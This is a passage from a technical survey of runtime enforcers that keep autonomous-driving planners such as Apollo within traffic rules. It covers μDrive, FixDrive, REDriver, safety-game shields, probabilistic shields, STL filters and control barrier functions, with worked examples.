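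Sarwar and colleagues measured an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event on a computer with a modest laptop processor. That is about 2% of a 0.2-second replanning cycle.

The corrections are much larger than the 10 m rule requires. At 15 seconds, the gap is 55.6 m, and with continued braking at 1 m/s² it would never fall below about 55 m. The first correction delays an acceleration even though the gap is almost ten times the minimum and growing. The enforcer is transparent with respect to the automaton, but the automaton is much stricter than the traffic rule it represents.

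Sarwar and colleagues derived the automaton's thresholds from a curve of the highest safe speed at each distance:

v_safe = √( v_f² + 2K(d − 10) )

Here v_f is the speed of the car ahead, d the gap, and K the maximum deceleration, 6 m/s². According to this curve, a car at 19.4 m/s needs a gap of only 25 m, and a car at 120 km/h, the highest speed considered, needs 87 m. The thresholds of 100 m and 70 m depend on distance alone, so they restrict slow cars almost as if they were fast. Thresholds that varied with speed would have allowed much later corrections.

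The example is a single simulated sequence in which the car ahead never brakes. The proof of soundness also assumes that every permitted situation has at least one command that leads to another permitted situation. In the dilemma zone at an amber light, no such command exists, so the enforcer would have nothing to insert. Shields, covered in the next section, keep the car out of such situations.

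### Three places to intervene

The cruise-control enforcer changes commands just before the car carries them out. Other enforcers edit the planned trajectory or adjust the planner's settings, such as how much distance the car keeps.

| What the enforcer changes | When the change takes effect | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final commands | at once | works with any planner and covers lamps as well as motion | a single command contains no plan for the following seconds |
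| Planned trajectory | when the car reaches the changed part | can start braking early and coordinate several seconds of driving | usually relies on the planner's own forecast |
| Planner settings | in the next planning cycle | the planner pursues the correction in every later plan | gives no guarantee and needs a planner with suitable settings |

#### Commands

An enforcer that changes commands needs no access to the planner. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole system as a black box and replaces a bad output within the same clock cycle. The paper also shows why a numerical output is harder to replace than an on/off one.

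In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an engine's mixture of air and fuel must stay within 20% of a reference value in one mode and within 2% in another. An older type of shield treats these as two unrelated yes-or-no conditions, so it can demand a mixture that is within 2% of the reference but not within 20%, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues exclude such combinations when they construct the shield.

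A correction can satisfy the rule and still be a bad one. When only the 20% limit applies, deviations of −19% and 0% are both allowed, but a signal that jumps between them may be unacceptable. Wu and colleagues therefore predict a smooth continuation from recent values, check that it satisfies the rule, and run a slower calculation only if it doesn't. Smoothness matters for brake commands too, since a car that alternates between hard and light braking could obey a distance rule and still throw its passengers about.

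#### Trajectories

An enforcer that edits the planned trajectory has several seconds to work with, so it can begin a stop earlier or lengthen a wait before the car has moved. However, its corrections depend on an accurate forecast. If the planner wrongly predicts that an oncoming car will stay out of the way, an enforcer that uses the same prediction will allow a turn in front of it.

#### Settings

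*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language for rules that adjust the planner while the car drives. Each rule specifies an event that activates it, any further conditions, the settings to apply, and usually an event that ends it. One example rule sets an expected speed of 15 km/h from 100 m before a junction until the car enters it.

The ending event matters because traffic situations last longer than one time step. A car that slows down when it detects a pedestrian should stay slow until the pedestrian is no longer nearby. A μDrive rule therefore works like an automaton with two states, active and inactive, and can express many requirements of the form "do this until that happens".

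In Apollo, most changes took effect about 0.1 seconds after the command, at the start of the next planning cycle. Lane changes took effect after about 1 second because the software had to calculate a new route first.

Wang and colleagues tested μDrive in ten simulated scenarios in which Apollo alone obeyed the rules in at most 40% of runs. With μDrive, it obeyed them in every run. A simple setting can prevent a violation that builds up over seconds, as the junction rule shows. Under the earlier amber-light assumptions, a car at 15 km/h can stop within 5 m and covers about 17 m while the light is amber, so it can always either stop or enter the junction before the amber ends, and there is no dilemma zone.

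At 15 km/h, the car takes 24 seconds to cover the last 100 m before each junction, compared with 7 seconds at 50 km/h. A speed of 76 km/h would already have been slow enough to remove the dilemma zone. Compliance rates don't measure the added time. Some of the successes also depended on a person. Apollo could not detect a congested junction, for example, so in such cases μDrive lets the user tell the car directly when to stop and when to set off, instead of relying on a rule.

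If two rules give the same setting different values, μDrive uses the value from the rule that became active first. This would be a problem for an enforcer, because a rule that limits the speed to 30 km/h in fog would have no effect if another rule had already set the limit to 40. For safety, the stricter value should apply regardless of the order.

### Repairing the settings after a violation

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced. FixDrive works offline, from the log of a drive that violated a traffic rule. It finds the moment of the violation and an earlier "near-miss", the first moment at which robustness fell to a chosen threshold. The model receives pictures of both moments and the text of the traffic rule, then writes a repair in μDrive's language. This takes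 at most 15 minutes and costs about 8 cents.

The choice of the earlier moment affected whether FixDrive found a working repair. It found one in all eight test scenarios with a threshold of 15, but failed in three with a threshold of 5. In one of those three, the car turns right and fails to yield to traffic going straight on. When the threshold was too low, the picture showed a car already in the way, and when it was too high, the turn had not yet begun and no problem was visible.

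Sun and colleagues compared FixDrive with unmodified Apollo and with REDriver, which edits the planned trajectory during the drive. For Apollo and REDriver, the table gives the share of runs without a violation. The language model wrote 20 repairs for each scenario, and the last column shows how many of them worked.

| Scenario | Apollo | REDriver | Working FixDrive repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails to yield when turning on green | 0% | 0% | 30% |
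| turns left at a stop sign without yielding | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| sets off and enters the junction on amber | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| enters the junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| approaches a congested junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

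With a working repair from FixDrive, the car complied in every run of every scenario, while REDriver never succeeded in four of the scenarios. In one of those four, according to Sun and colleagues, Apollo decided not to yield because it wrongly predicted that the other car would not be in its way, and REDriver could not reverse that decision. FixDrive's repair made the planner keep more distance whenever a vehicle was less than 10 m ahead, so the car could avoid the collision despite the wrong prediction.

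Larger margins can also get a stuck car moving. Apollo sometimes stopped too close behind a stationary vehicle to overtake it. Making it keep more distance gave it room to pull out, and an enforcer that only blocks commands could not have done that.

The comparison favors FixDrive, though, because it used a record of the car's earlier failure in each scenario and could try 20 repairs in the simulator, keeping those that worked. REDriver had to correct the plan during the drive, without testing corrections first. The FixDrive repairs achieved full compliance partly because of this selection, since Sun and colleagues counted a repair as working only if it prevented the violation.

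Sun and colleagues ran a better test of the 22 repairs by applying them all elsewhere, in 269 of Apollo's standard scenarios. The car reached its destination in 253 of them, compared with 244 without the repairs, and accidents fell from 9 to 8. These are small improvements, and the test did not measure compliance with traffic law.

### Do rules about a single moment suffice?

AgentSpec's results seem to challenge the idea that rules about sequences need special treatment. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed AgentSpec mainly for agents built on language models, such as programs that write and run code, but also applied it to Apollo. Each rule has a triggering event, a check and an action to enforce. When the trigger is a change in the car's surroundings, the check uses only the current state, yet the car complied in 100% of runs in all eight FixDrive scenarios.

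Wang and colleagues took both the rules and the scenarios from FixDrive, which had already selected repairs that worked in exactly these situations. The result shows that AgentSpec can express and apply those repairs, but it is not a success independent of FixDrive's.

The collision rule also shows that AgentSpec leaves most driving decisions to Apollo's planner. When a vehicle is less than 10 m ahead, the rule sets the following distance to 10 m, the yielding distance to 15 m and the overtaking distance to 20 m, along with two settings for stopping and slowing down. Over many cycles, the planner then works out when to brake, how long to wait and when to drive on. A check on a single moment therefore leads to a sequence of corrective actions.

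An enforcer can apply some rules about sequences without remembering earlier events. For example, a rule that checks a school bus's signals at every change, and keeps a stopped car in place while they are active, would enforce the wait.

A three-second halt at a stop sign, by contrast, needs the timer mentioned earlier. Without one, a rule that stops the car whenever it is at the line would keep it there forever, and a rule that ends once the car has stopped would let it leave immediately. μDrive has a setting for the waiting time, so the planner does the counting. None of the eight scenarios tests a minimum wait, which would be the hardest kind of rule for AgentSpec.

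Wang and colleagues also asked a language model, OpenAI's o1, to write the driving rules from the traffic laws, without giving it examples of working rules. Its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. In two others, the rule did not specify the right behaviour at traffic lights. In the last, the model applied the 30 km/h limit for bad weather only to the fast lane. These are mistakes in translating the law, so they are not evidence about whether checking the current state is enough. They are also limited evidence about current models, since o1 dates from 2024.

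The collision-avoidance rule from o1 makes the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle is within 5 m. The rule passed its tests, but it checks only the current distance to the obstacle and ignores the car's stopping distance. With full braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within 5 m only if it is travelling at 32 km/h or less. At 50 km/h, it would still hit a stationary obstacle at about 38 km/h. The hand-selected rule acts at 10 m and lets the planner slow the car smoothly, but 10 m is also too short to stop for a sudden obstacle at 50 km/h.

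Checking the current state therefore seems to be enough when the planner can already perform the manoeuvre and only needs different settings. Newer systems are less likely to meet this condition. Wang and colleagues designed μDrive for planners with hand-written rules, where other software can change settings such as the following distance. A neural network that turns camera images into a trajectory has no such setting unless its developers build one in, so an enforcer usually has to change the trajectory or the commands instead.

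Sun and colleagues regard corrections during the drive as a last resort and prefer to repair the planner's settings, because a repair carries over to later drives. But FixDrive needs a recorded violation or near-miss before it can write a repair. When a car meets a new situation, there may be no repair for it yet, and then only a correction during the drive can prevent a violation.

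## Allowing only actions that leave a lawful way to continue

A correction during the drive works only if the car still has a lawful way to continue. A shield is an enforcer that ensures it does. Before the car carries out an action, the shield checks whether the car could still obey the rule afterwards, however other road users behave within assumed limits. If not, the shield blocks or replaces the action.

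### A game between the car and its surroundings

The calculation behind a shield treats driving as a two-player game, called a safety game. The car chooses an action, such as braking, and the surroundings respond in any way the model permits, such as a light changing, a pedestrian stepping out or another car speeding up. The car wins if the game goes on forever without the car breaking the rule. The winning region contains every situation from which the car can win against every response the model permits.

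Software finds the winning region by working backwards from the violations:

1. Start with every situation that does not itself break the rule.
2. Remove each situation in which every available action has some response that leads out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

A car drives along a road divided into cells, toward an obstacle that never moves. In each step the car moves a whole number of cells, and this number can change by at most one from one step to the next. If the car has just moved 3 cells, it must move at least 2 in the next step and at least 1 in the step after that before it can stand still, so it needs 2 + 1 = 3 free cells to stop. If only 2 cells are free, a collision is already unavoidable, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

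The table shows the round in which the calculation removes each situation.

| Cells moved in the last step | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | round 3 | safe |

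Round 1 removes the situations in which the next move must hit the obstacle. A car that has just moved 3 cells and has 2 free cells ahead can move 2 without a collision. But it would then have no free cells after a move of 2, a situation that round 1 has already removed, so round 2 removes the earlier situation too. In general, a car that has just moved v cells needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells, which is the grid version of the stopping distance v²/(2a).

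The shield allows exactly the moves that end in a safe situation. After a move of 3 cells, the car may speed up to 4 if it has at least 10 free cells. With 6 to 9 free cells, it may keep its speed or slow down, and with 3 to 5 it must slow down. These limits serve the same purpose as the time-to-comply, but cover every situation in advance rather than just one planned trajectory.

Unlike the obstacle, a traffic light gives the surroundings a choice, because it can turn amber at any moment. The dilemma zone described earlier therefore lies outside the winning region even while the light is green.

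*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) distinguishes shields placed before the planner from those placed after it. A pre-shield gives the planner a list of allowed actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the planner choose and replaces the action only if it is not on the list. Both use the same winning region. A shield that allows every action that keeps the car inside this region interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if the car could no longer be guaranteed to follow the rule afterwards.

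Such a least-interfering shield may not exist for rules without a deadline. Cano's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), shows this with a rule that an agent must take a certain action at least once. Suppose a car must signal at least once. If the planner never signals, the shield has to force the signal at some step. But whichever step it picks, some other planner would have signalled on its own one step later, so the shield would interfere with that planner unnecessarily. With a deadline, the shield can wait until the last permitted step.

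The guarantee also depends on what the game includes. Wu and colleagues compute their shield from a game whose opponent is the faulty software. As written, one of their driving rules requires a vehicle to stand practically still for 2 seconds, starting the moment another vehicle comes too close. Unless a user adds the car's braking limits to the game, the shield can call for a stop faster than the brakes allow. Computing the shield for this rule took 0.21 seconds, and corrections in their tests took at most about half a millisecond.

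### Storing the past in the state

The earlier objection, that many rules can be checked from the current state alone, holds only if that state includes the relevant part of the past.

For the stop sign, suppose the software takes five steps a second, so the three-second halt lasts 15 steps. A timer in the state counts the steps at standstill behind the line, from 0 to 15. It returns to 0 if the car moves too early and stays at 15 once the halt is complete. Until the timer reaches 15, the stop line is treated like the obstacle in the small example, and the car may not cross it. The winning region then has one part for each of the 16 timer values, and the shield needs only the current timer value, position and speed to check an action.

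Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner worked out how much of the past a shield has to store for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. If s(t) is the car's position at step t and each step lasts one unit of time, then:

- speed = s(t) − s(t−1)
- acceleration = s(t) − 2s(t−1) + s(t−2)
- jerk = s(t) − 3s(t−1) + 3s(t−2) − s(t−3)

For positions 0, 3, 6 and 7, the speeds are 3, 3 and 1, the accelerations are 0 and −2, and the jerk is −2. A speed limit therefore constrains two successive positions, an acceleration limit three, and a jerk limit four. Cano and colleagues say that a rule has order k if it is a condition on k + 1 successive states. They also prove the converse, that limits of this kind can express every such condition.

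Cano and colleagues prove that the shield can store k states instead of all k + 1, because the last one is the state that the proposed action would produce. In the small example, the limit on acceleration is a rule of order 2, and the shield stores the car's position and last move, which is equivalent to storing two positions.

They also prove that, for every k ≥ 2, some rules need all k stored states. A tunnel with an arrow at its entrance, pointing left or right, illustrates the proof. The car passes the arrow, then k − 1 identical cells, and at the end must turn the way the arrow pointed. A shield that stores fewer than k states has only the identical cells in memory when the car must turn, so it gets one of the two cases wrong.

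Some rules of order k need far less memory than this. On a road of 100 cells, there are up to 100¹⁵ sequences of 15 positions, but the timer at the stop sign multiplies the number of situations by only 16. A designer who knows which facts about the past matter can save a lot of work.

### Where the cost goes

In the worst case, the time to compute the shield grows with the number of states raised to the power k + 1. Cano and colleagues reduce the work by solving the limits in order. Their software first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the obstacle. It then considers speeds only for those positions, accelerations only for the speeds not yet ruled out, and so on. The resulting shield allows the same actions as one computed in a single pass.

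The experiments compared three methods on a simulated car that moves across a two-dimensional grid towards a wall. The surroundings can cause small, random-looking deviations, which may be as unfavourable as possible. The baseline method stores k + 1 states, the direct method stores k, and the third method solves the limits in order. Each method had 60 seconds on a laptop. The table shows some of the results.

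| Grid | Highest order limited | Baseline | Direct | In order | Largest share removed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 × 41 | 3 (jerk) | 39.7 s | 1.92 s | 1.37 s | 0% |
| 471 × 121 | 4 | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 90% |
| 541 × 121 | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 90% |
| 541 × 121, faster car and looser limits | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | 0% |
| 21 × 21, limits A | 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.54 s | 90% |
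| 21 × 21, limits B | 5 | 46.5 s | 5.44 s | 6.52 s | 59% |

Storing one state fewer made the calculation six to twenty times as fast in the selected cases where the baseline finished. Solving in order helped most when the lower limits had already ruled out most of the possibilities. On the 471 × 121 grid, it also cut memory use from 2,465 to 956 megabytes. With limits B, it was slightly slower than the direct method because the lower limits removed nothing until the last stage.

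These games have one car and a fixed wall. Adding a second car on the largest grid would raise the number of position combinations from about 65,000 to over 4 billion, not counting any history the software stores.

Late information similarly makes a shield slower to compute. Cano Córdoba computed shields for a car approaching a junction without lights or signs in the CARLA simulator, where a second car might brake or accelerate at any time. The model used positions in steps of 2 m, speeds in steps of 1 m/s and time steps of 0.5 seconds, which gives about 1.1 million combinations for the two cars. When the other car's position arrives late, the shield also has to store the actions it has allowed since that position was measured. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without a delay, and 13, 48 and 167 seconds with delays of one, two and three time steps.

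The shields prevented collisions in every junction scenario tested, but the guarantee covers only behaviour that the model contains. In the model, both cars brake and accelerate at 2 m/s², while a real driver can brake four times as hard. Cano Córdoba also reports that rounding errors occasionally put the simulated car in a state for which the shield had no allowed action. No violation followed, but the shield's behaviour in such a state is undefined.

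At runtime, the shield only looks up the current state, because the reasoning about the future is done beforehand. That calculation grows quickly with the amount of history, the number of road users and the fineness of the grid. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts about the past to include in the state and how the surroundings might change.

### Shields that weigh probabilities

An ordinary shield treats a pedestrian who might conceivably jump into the road like one already walking into it. A probabilistic shield accounts for how likely each of the pedestrian's possible responses is. Its model is a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities also depend on the car's actions.

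In the version that Cano Córdoba describes, the shield allows action a in state s if

P(avoid | s, a) ≥ λ · P(avoid | s)

The left side is the chance of avoiding a collision if the car takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. P(avoid | s) is the same chance if the car takes the safest action now instead of a. The number λ sets how strict the shield is, from 0, where it allows every action, to 1, where it allows only the safest ones.

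Suppose braking avoids a collision with 99% probability, coasting with 97% and accelerating with 80%. With λ = 0.95, the threshold is 94%, so the car may brake or coast. With λ = 0.99, the threshold is 98%, so the car has to brake.

The shield always allows at least one action because its threshold is relative to the best available chance of staying safe. If the safest action avoids a collision 90% of the time, a shield with λ = 0.5 allows any action that avoids one at least 45% of the time. An ordinary shield would allow no action in that state, since none guarantees safety.

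The relative threshold limits how much a single decision may reduce the chance of satisfying the safety property, but the losses can add up over several decisions. If the chances refer to the whole remaining drive, a planner that always picks an action right at the threshold of λ = 0.95 could reduce a 99% chance of avoiding a collision to about 59% in ten steps.

Cano Córdoba built a probabilistic shield for a car that parks itself in a car park full of pedestrians, as a gentler alternative to automatic emergency braking. The model of the car comes from a detailed simulation of a real vehicle. For each combination of pedal position and speed, the software ran the simulation 100 times with slightly different values and counted the resulting changes in speed. Pedestrians in the model move at random, children most erratically and older people least. A pedestrian's velocity in one step doesn't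 affect their velocity in the next, so a child can reverse direction instantly.

To keep the model small, each shield accounts for only one pedestrian. The car may take an action only if the shields for all nearby pedestrians allow it. In principle, this rule can leave the car with no allowed action, as when it can avoid one pedestrian only by accelerating and another only by braking. Cano Córdoba did not encounter such a case, probably because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds. The problem could be more serious on a faster road.

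### Filters for continuous motion

A real car moves continuously, and its acceleration can take any value within a range. A grid fine enough to represent this well may be too large to solve. Many enforcers for continuous motion therefore calculate corrections during the drive, making the smallest change to the planner's command that still leaves the car a lawful way to continue.

#### Searching for a compliant future at every step

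Baird and Coogan, in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, describe such a filter for rules written in STL. At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. It takes the planner's command and the recorded states of the last h steps, where h is the number of future steps needed to evaluate the rule once.
2. It searches for a sequence of N commands, starting now, that the vehicle can carry out.
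3. It requires the rule to hold at every time from h steps ago until near the end of the sequence.
4. It requires the sequence to end in a persistently safe set, a set of states from which a known strategy keeps the rule forever.
5. Among all sequences that qualify, it chooses one whose first command is closest to the planner's.
6. It carries out that first command and starts again at the next time step.

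The filter has to consider the recent past because a duty may still be pending. If another car cut in one second ago, the ego vehicle has two seconds left to restore the gap, and a check that started from the present would overlook that deadline. For a car in front of a red light, the persistently safe set could be the states in which the car is stopped behind the line.

The requirement about the end of the sequence gives the filter recursive feasibility, which Baird and Coogan call persistent feasibility. This means that if the search has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The filter can reuse the rest of its previous solution, as with the stored command sequence described earlier, and add one command from the strategy for the safe set. In the small example, a filter without this requirement looks only one step ahead. When the car has just moved 3 cells and has 5 free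 cells ahead, the filter lets it move 3 more, because that causes no collision. It then allows a move of 2 cells into the last free cell. At the next step every command causes a collision, so the search has no solution.

Baird and Coogan tested the filter on a simple simulated object whose acceleration can take any value from −1 to 1. Its position had to stay between 0.9 and 1.1, but could leave this range for up to 2 seconds if it then stayed inside for 2 seconds:

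G( ¬in_range ⇒ F[0,2] G[0,2] in_range )

In one test, the object started at position 1.1 and the controller constantly commanded full acceleration. With time steps of one second, the filter let the object move out to 2.1, kept it there for the permitted two seconds, brought it back to 1.1 and held it there for two more.

The object thus obeyed the rule but used its full allowance. A filter that changes the planner's actions as little as possible does this whenever those actions work against the rule. After a cut-in, it might restore the safe gap only at the end of the 3 seconds, which is lawful but leaves no time to spare. Engineers who want the gap restored sooner have to build that into the rule or into how the filter measures the size of a change.

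For one object moving along a line, the search took between 10 and 49 milliseconds per step, or up to about a quarter of a 0.2-second replanning cycle. The time can rise steeply with longer rules, because "or" and "eventually" force the software to choose between alternatives. Baird and Coogan say that this type of optimisation suits only short time horizons and fairly simple formulas.

The proof also assumes that the object moves exactly as the model predicts. The tests included no disturbances or other road users. If a car's brakes deliver 10% less force than expected, the remaining actions in the previous sequence may no longer end in the safe set, and then a solution at the next step is no longer guaranteed.

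#### Editing the signal without a model of the car

Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic*, avoid the search altogether. "CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines controlled by software. One of their examples requires a vehicle to stop between 5 and 10 seconds from now, with its speed never above 30 until then:

(v ≤ 30) U[5,10] (v = 0)

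The enforcer works in three stages. First, it turns the continuous speed signal into a list of events. An event occurs whenever one of the conditions, here v ≤ 30 and v = 0, becomes true or false, and also at 0, 5 and 10 seconds, when the requirements may change. Next, a timed transducer, which is an automaton with a clock, outputs for each event whether the signal is acceptable and, if not, which condition has to become true. Finally, the enforcer finds the closest value that makes that condition true.

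In the test of this rule, the vehicle's speed briefly rose above 30 four times. The enforcer cut off these peaks and left the rest of the signal unchanged. For this rule and two others, the enforcer took between 0.08 and 0.34 milliseconds to correct signals with 2 to 20 violations.

Su and colleagues count it as an advantage that the enforcer needs no analysis of which states the system can reach, but for a moving car the lack of this analysis is also the method's main weakness. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when the 10 seconds run out, the transducer requires a speed of zero at that instant. With full braking at 8 m/s², the car would have had to start slowing down 2.5 seconds earlier. The corrected signal satisfies the formula, but the car cannot follow it. The method permits a small advance warning, but this solves the problem only if the warning is at least as long as the stopping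 time.

The approach fits quantities that electronics can change almost at once. An instant correction is realistic for another of the test rules, which limits a battery's charging current between 2 and 10 seconds unless the voltage has already reached 4.2 volts.

The enforcer also does not accept formulas that nest one temporal operator inside another. This excludes the formula Baird and Coogan tested, which has "always" inside "eventually", and the stop-sign rule, which has "historically" inside "once". The enforcer is fast partly because it does not handle the problems that make sequences hard to correct.

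#### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions reduce the check to a single inequality at each moment. An engineer chooses a function h of the state that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

for some constant γ > 0, so h may fall quickly while it is large but only slowly near zero, and never below it.

For a car approaching a stop line, h can be the distance d to the line minus the stopping distance, d − v²/(2a). If a is 3 m/s² and u is the car's acceleration, the inequality becomes

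u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 16.7 m to stop under full braking of 3 m/s². With γ = 0.5 per second, a car at that speed may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² when it is 40 m from the line. At 30 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 16.7 m it must brake fully. A shield that interferes as little as possible would let the car continue at constant speed until shortly before the 16.7 m mark. The barrier function makes it brake earlier and more gently, and a smaller γ makes the intervention start earlier still.

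This filter is recursively feasible because the right-hand side never falls below −3 m/s² while h is positive or zero, so braking at 3 m/s² always satisfies the inequality. This depends on the choice of h. If h were just the distance to the line, its rate of change would be −v, which braking does not alter at that instant, so the inequality would not constrain braking. High-order barrier functions handle such cases by also limiting how the rate of change develops, as Cano and colleagues mention when comparing these methods with their own.

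The method needs a model of continuous motion, a suitable function h, and a proof that an allowed command exists everywhere on the boundary. On ice, where the car may brake at only 2 m/s², the proof for the function above fails. An ordinary barrier function also describes a fixed set of safe states, like a shield without a timer. Su and colleagues note that other researchers have extended barrier functions to STL rules. For the three-second halt, the simplest solution is again to add a timer, and to remove the barrier at the line once the timer reaches three seconds.

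### Too much caution

Worst-case assumptions can make a car almost unusable. Cano Córdoba's pedestrian model lets a person move 1 m in any direction within 0.5 seconds. Suppose someone stands on the pavement 1 m from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 12 m to stop under full braking and covers 7 m in half a second. If it is between 7 and 12 m away when the person steps out, it can neither stop in time nor pass first. This gap disappears only at 29 km/h or less, even if we don't count collisions where the person walks into the side of the car. A shield based on these assumptions would slow the car to 29 km/h for every such pedestrian.

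Delayed information makes the shield more cautious still. After 1.5 seconds, the same pedestrian may be 3 m from the last known position, and the shield must allow for every position in between. In one of Cano Córdoba's experiments, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a shield kept it from colliding with a child. In 2,000 steps, it collected about 50 treasures when the shield had current information and 30 when the information was three steps old. The shielded car at the junction also began braking earlier as the delay grew, and the shield often switched on and off because the dangers it allowed for did not occur. Cano Córdoba concludes that this raises doubts about whether shields that don't use probabilities are viable.

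One response is to use probabilities. If one pedestrian in a million steps out at the wrong moment, driving on avoids a collision 99.9999% of the time, and a shield with λ = 0.99 lets the car pass. But the same shield would also let the car pass if one pedestrian in a hundred stepped out, which is unacceptable for a car that passes hundreds of people a day. For such decisions, λ has to be extremely close to 1, and the model has to be accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand. Even ProbGuard's much rougher estimates required hundreds of recorded drives.

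Designers can also divide the work between two systems. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) does this for pedestrians the car may not be able to see. One system is a computed driving policy that accounts for uncertainty about the pedestrian's position. The other is an emergency brake that acts only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable. In the test scenarios, unnecessary braking was less frequent with both systems than with the emergency brake alone.

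This arrangement does not provide the strict guarantee of a shield. If the probabilistic policy wrongly predicts what a pedestrian will do, the emergency brake may engage after the car has left the winning region, too late to prevent a collision but still able to reduce the impact speed. A worst-case shield avoids this by making the car slow down for everyone on the pavement. The better choice depends on how often pedestrians step into the road and how much delay passengers and other road users will accept to rule out a rare collision.

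## Repairing a plan by adjusting the earliest risky waypoint

The filter that Baird and Coogan describe searches for a whole new sequence of commands at every step. REDriver does much less work because it changes only the first waypoint in the plan that comes too close to breaking a rule.

Sun and colleagues presented REDriver in April 2024 as the first enforcer for rules as varied as a national traffic code. Earlier enforcers for driving software mostly guarded against collisions or faults, and usually responded by braking hard, stopping the car or restarting part of the software. REDriver accepts any rule written in its version of STL. It takes its formulas for Chinese traffic law from LawBreaker, an older tool that also generates scenarios in which Apollo breaks those laws.

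### The algorithm

In each planning cycle, REDriver does the following:

1. It combines the planned trajectory with the forecast to form a trace. The states of the lamps are still unknown, so it tries each combination of "on" and "off" and accepts the plan if any of them satisfies the rule.
2. It calculates the robustness of the trace. If this score is above a threshold θ, the plan goes to the control module unchanged.
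3. Otherwise, it scores the first waypoint alone, then the first two, and so on, until the score falls to θ or below. The last waypoint it added is the one to change.
4. It calculates the gradient of the score for each quantity at that waypoint, meaning how fast the score rises or falls as the quantity changes.
5. Among the quantities the car controls, such as speed, lane and distance to the stop line, it picks the one with the largest gradient, positive or negative.
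6. It changes that quantity by (θ − score) / gradient. If the score falls, it halves the change until the score improves.

The threshold provides a margin in case the forecast is wrong. The halving is necessary because a gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes. Suppose a rule requires a speed between 10 and 100, and the car is at 8, so the score is −2. The gradient indicates that the speed should rise, but raising it to 103 would lower the score to −3. Half that increase brings the speed to 55.5, well within the limits.

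Step 4 needs a score that changes smoothly. The exact minimum has abrupt changes of slope wherever a different moment becomes the worst one, so Sun and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth versions:

smooth max(x₁, …, xₘ) = (1/a) · ln( e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ) )

smooth min(x₁, …, xₘ) = −smooth max(−x₁, …, −xₘ)

The larger a is, the closer these approximations come to the exact values. REDriver uses a = 10. For the rule "always faster than 5 m/s" and speeds of 7.01, 6.13, 5.44 and 5.09 m/s, the exact score is 0.09 and the smooth score is 0.087. The gradient for the last speed is 0.97, so raising that speed by 0.1 m/s raises the smooth score by almost 0.1. The gradients for the other three speeds add up to 0.03.

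### A red light, worked through

Sun and colleagues apply the method to the five-waypoint plan described earlier, in which the car crosses the stop line on red. They set θ to 10.

| Waypoint | Distance to stop line (m) | Forecast light | Score of the plan up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44 | green | 42 |
| 2 s | 30.66 | yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 19.17 | yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 8.15 | yellow | 6.15 |
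| 8 s | −0.75 | red | 0 |

The red-light formula applies only within 2 m of the line, so the first four scores are the distance to the line minus 2. The last score, 0, counts as a violation.

The score first drops below 10 at 6 seconds. At that waypoint, the gradient is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line, 0.5 for the distance to the junction, and almost zero for everything else. The required change is therefore (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 m, and REDriver moves the waypoint back from 35.85 to 28.15 m.

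This is twice as far as necessary. The line and the junction are in the same place, so moving the car back increases both distances, and the score rises by the full 7.7 to 13.85. A move of 3.85 m would have raised the score to 10. The halving in step 6 doesn't correct this because the score went up.

A bigger problem is that the repaired plan still takes the car through the red light. The waypoint at 8 seconds stays at 44.75 m, past the line at 44 m. To reach it from the new position, the car would have to cover 16.6 m in 2 seconds, an average of 8.3 m/s, whereas the original plan has it slowing from 5.1 to 3.9 m/s. Following the waypoints exactly, the car would slow almost to walking pace and then accelerate at about 3.3 m/s² towards the red light. Braking steadily at 0.8 m/s² from 4 seconds onwards would have been a consistent repair, stopping the car at the line about 11 seconds into the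 plan.

Real plans have waypoints much closer together, so moving one causes larger jumps in speed. If the waypoints are 0.2 seconds apart and the car is travelling at 5 m/s, moving one back by half a metre implies an acceleration of 25 m/s², about three times what full braking can produce. The control module can only approximate such a plan.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how the values in a plan depend on each other. They treat the planner as a black box and argue that accounting for these dependencies would require a physical model so complete that building it would amount to rebuilding the planner.

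### When the next plan makes up for it

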